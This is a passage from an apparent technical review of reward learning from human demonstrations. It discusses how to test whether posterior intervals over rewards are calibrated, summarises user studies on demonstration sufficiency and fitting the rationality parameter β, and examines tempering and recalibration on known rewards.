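The experimenter chooses a simulated person's reward and so knows what it is. Chan and colleagues explain that the test can't simply be repeated with real people, because it needs pairs of behaviour and true reward, and the experimenter would have to infer each person's reward from what they do or say. If the experimenter's assumptions about human biases were wrong, the "true" rewards would be wrong too, and the test could pass because of that error.

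Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the reward. They tell participants how many points each outcome is worth and ask them to maximise the total. Researchers can then check whether the intervals contain the assigned values, which makes this the only design discussed here that can measure coverage of the reward directly. However, participants may also care about finishing quickly or avoiding boredom. Paying them according to their points should help. The assigned reward also contains only features the experimenter thought of, so this design can't reveal a missing feature.

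Researchers can instead let people pursue their own goals and ask them to rate the learned policy. This tests the policy on goals people care about, but researchers can't tell from a rating of 4 out of 5 whether the policy loss was below a stated bound. People may also miss a policy's mistakes, especially in situations they weren't shown.

A researcher can also test the posterior on later choices. If the posterior gives a 90% probability that a person prefers policy A to policy B, the researcher can show the person both and ask which they prefer. The comparison has to allow for mistakes in the answer. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B with probability 90% and 1 less with probability 10%, and the person answers with β = 2. They will choose A 80% of the time even if the posterior is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who expected 90% would wrongly conclude that the posterior was overconfident.

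### Studies with assigned rewards

Ghosal and colleagues assigned five reward functions to each of seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons per reward function. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls. To infer each reward, they first fitted β on that person's responses to the other four.

For demonstrations, the fitted β led to policies that lost less return than the default β = 1. For comparisons, fitting β made little difference because people answered almost perfectly. The advantage of fitting β was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, since it could then avoid unreliable demonstrations. This is decent evidence that β depends on the task and the interface, and that a single default is unsafe. But the 35 trials come from only seven people, and lost return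 again doesn't show whether the posteriors had the right width.

Hong and colleagues collected recordings of ten people trying to land the simulated spacecraft. The game fixed the position of the landing pad, which served as the true reward parameter. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all ten people and used it as the demonstrator. The learner's model of the demonstrator mixed near-optimal play with this imitation policy, and the reward error fell as the imitation policy's share rose.

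The result at the 100% end of that curve was guaranteed, because the learner there had a perfect model of the demonstrator. The middle is more informative because it shows that partial improvements in the model also helped. But the "person" in this experiment is an average of ten people, which removes the individual differences that a population-level posterior would have to cover.

### The user study of demonstration sufficiency

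Trinh and colleagues tested their rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations on 11 people recruited on a university campus. Each person taught a robot in a gridworld and in a driving task, using an online interface. In the gridworld, they received a randomly generated reward function, shown as a value for each colour. In the driving task, they wrote their own by assigning weights to the three lanes, collisions and dirt. They then gave demonstrations one at a time until the stopping rule was met.

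The robot stopped when its 95% bound on normalised policy loss reached 0.3. Each person also tried the two simpler stopping rules from the simulations, without knowing which rule was in use. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how well the policy matched what they intended.

| Task | Measure | Loss bound | Unchanged policy | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
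| Gridworld | Average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving | Share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving | Average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings weren't. The study suggests that the rule can stop much earlier without an obvious drop in satisfaction, but it doesn't show that people preferred the policies from the loss bound.

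People made mistakes even though they knew the reward. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task, where they followed weights they had written themselves. They also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because people chose informative states, whereas the simulation picked states at random. The likelihood treats the choice of state as uninformative, so this is another mismatch, but it probably does no harm beyond making the learner too cautious.

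Trinh and colleagues conclude that their method determined sufficiency accurately despite the mistakes, but ratings can't establish this. The researchers had a written reward for every person and task, so they could have computed the true policy loss and counted how often it was below the bound. That would have given only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If each person did both tasks once with this rule, there were 22 trials, and even if the bound had held in all of them, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of 12%. The two trials from one person also aren't independent.

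### Widening the posterior by tempering

When the posterior is too narrow, the simplest repair is to count the evidence for less. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)^{\eta}\,P(R)$$

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it is the prior. In the opening example, η = 0.25 turns the overconfident 98% into the correct 73%.

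There, tempering has the same effect as lowering β from 2 to 0.5, but in general the two differ. Tempering flattens the likelihood without moving its peak, while lowering β can move the peak. Tempering can therefore widen intervals but can't correct the estimate at their centre.

Tempering is therefore of limited use against systematic bias. For the estimate that a wrong model shifts by 0.1, with a nearly flat prior, restoring 90% coverage requires an η of about 0.25 with 400 demonstrations and about 0.07 with 2,500. No fixed η works, because the shift stays the same while the untempered posterior keeps narrowing as demonstrations are added. A tester who tunes η on small sets of demonstrations and then applies it to large ones will get overconfident intervals again.

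Choosing η also requires some source of truth. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach for treatment effects. It replaces the likelihood with a loss function, then calibrates the posterior so that its intervals reach their stated coverage. Standard assumptions in causal inference guarantee that the true effect minimises the chosen loss, but reward learning has no such guarantee when the demonstrator model is wrong. The same calibration would then give intervals with good coverage of the reward that best fits the demonstrations under the wrong model, which isn't the person's reward.

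None of the reward studies above tempered a likelihood and measured coverage. The nearest test is again Brown and Niekum's, in which lowering β made the bound on policy loss reliable. Lowering β weakens the evidence, as tempering does, and their demonstrator made random mistakes, a kind of error that weaker evidence can handle. Lee and colleagues use a tempered likelihood in a simple example, but they treat it as a known distortion whose effect on coverage they want to measure, and they estimate a normal mean rather than a reward.

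### Recalibrating on known rewards

If people's rewards are known in some trials, one can adjust the intervals without finding out what is wrong with the model. The procedure resembles the conformal method for reward models:

1. Assign a reward to each of 99 people, collect demonstrations and run the usual inference.
2. For each person, find the smallest credible level at which the interval contains the assigned value. A true value at the edge of the 97% interval gives 97%.
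3. Sort the 99 levels and take the 90th smallest.
4. Use that level for new people wherever the user asks for 90%.

If the 90th smallest level is 99.5%, then the model's 99.5% intervals behave like 90% intervals. The guarantee is distribution-free, but it requires that new people be exchangeable with the old ones. A 90% interval also requires at least nine people. With seven, as in the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, even the largest level guarantees only 7/8, or 87.5%, coverage. Extra trials with the same person add less information than trials with new people, because that person's habits affect all of them.

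As with the conformal intervals for reward models, the 90% coverage is only an average, so it can be much lower for careless users than for careful ones. Calibrating separately for each person would avoid this, but few people would do dozens of artificial tasks before using a robot.

Fitting β on known rewards requires much less, because it estimates only one number. Ghosal and colleagues have tried it with people, and Trinh and colleagues suggest a similar stage before their robot starts collecting demonstrations. But fitting β corrects only that one parameter of the model, and nobody in these studies checked whether the resulting intervals had the stated coverage. Lee and colleagues describe ways to correct the intervals, but these address only computational errors.

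Both repairs also assume that what is learned about people from assigned rewards still holds when they pursue their own. Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this depends on the demonstrator's bias. The fitted β was nearly the same across rewards for short-sighted demonstrators, but varied much more for optimistic ones. An optimist's mistakes depend on what they are hoping for, so a β fitted on assigned rewards may be wrong for their own.
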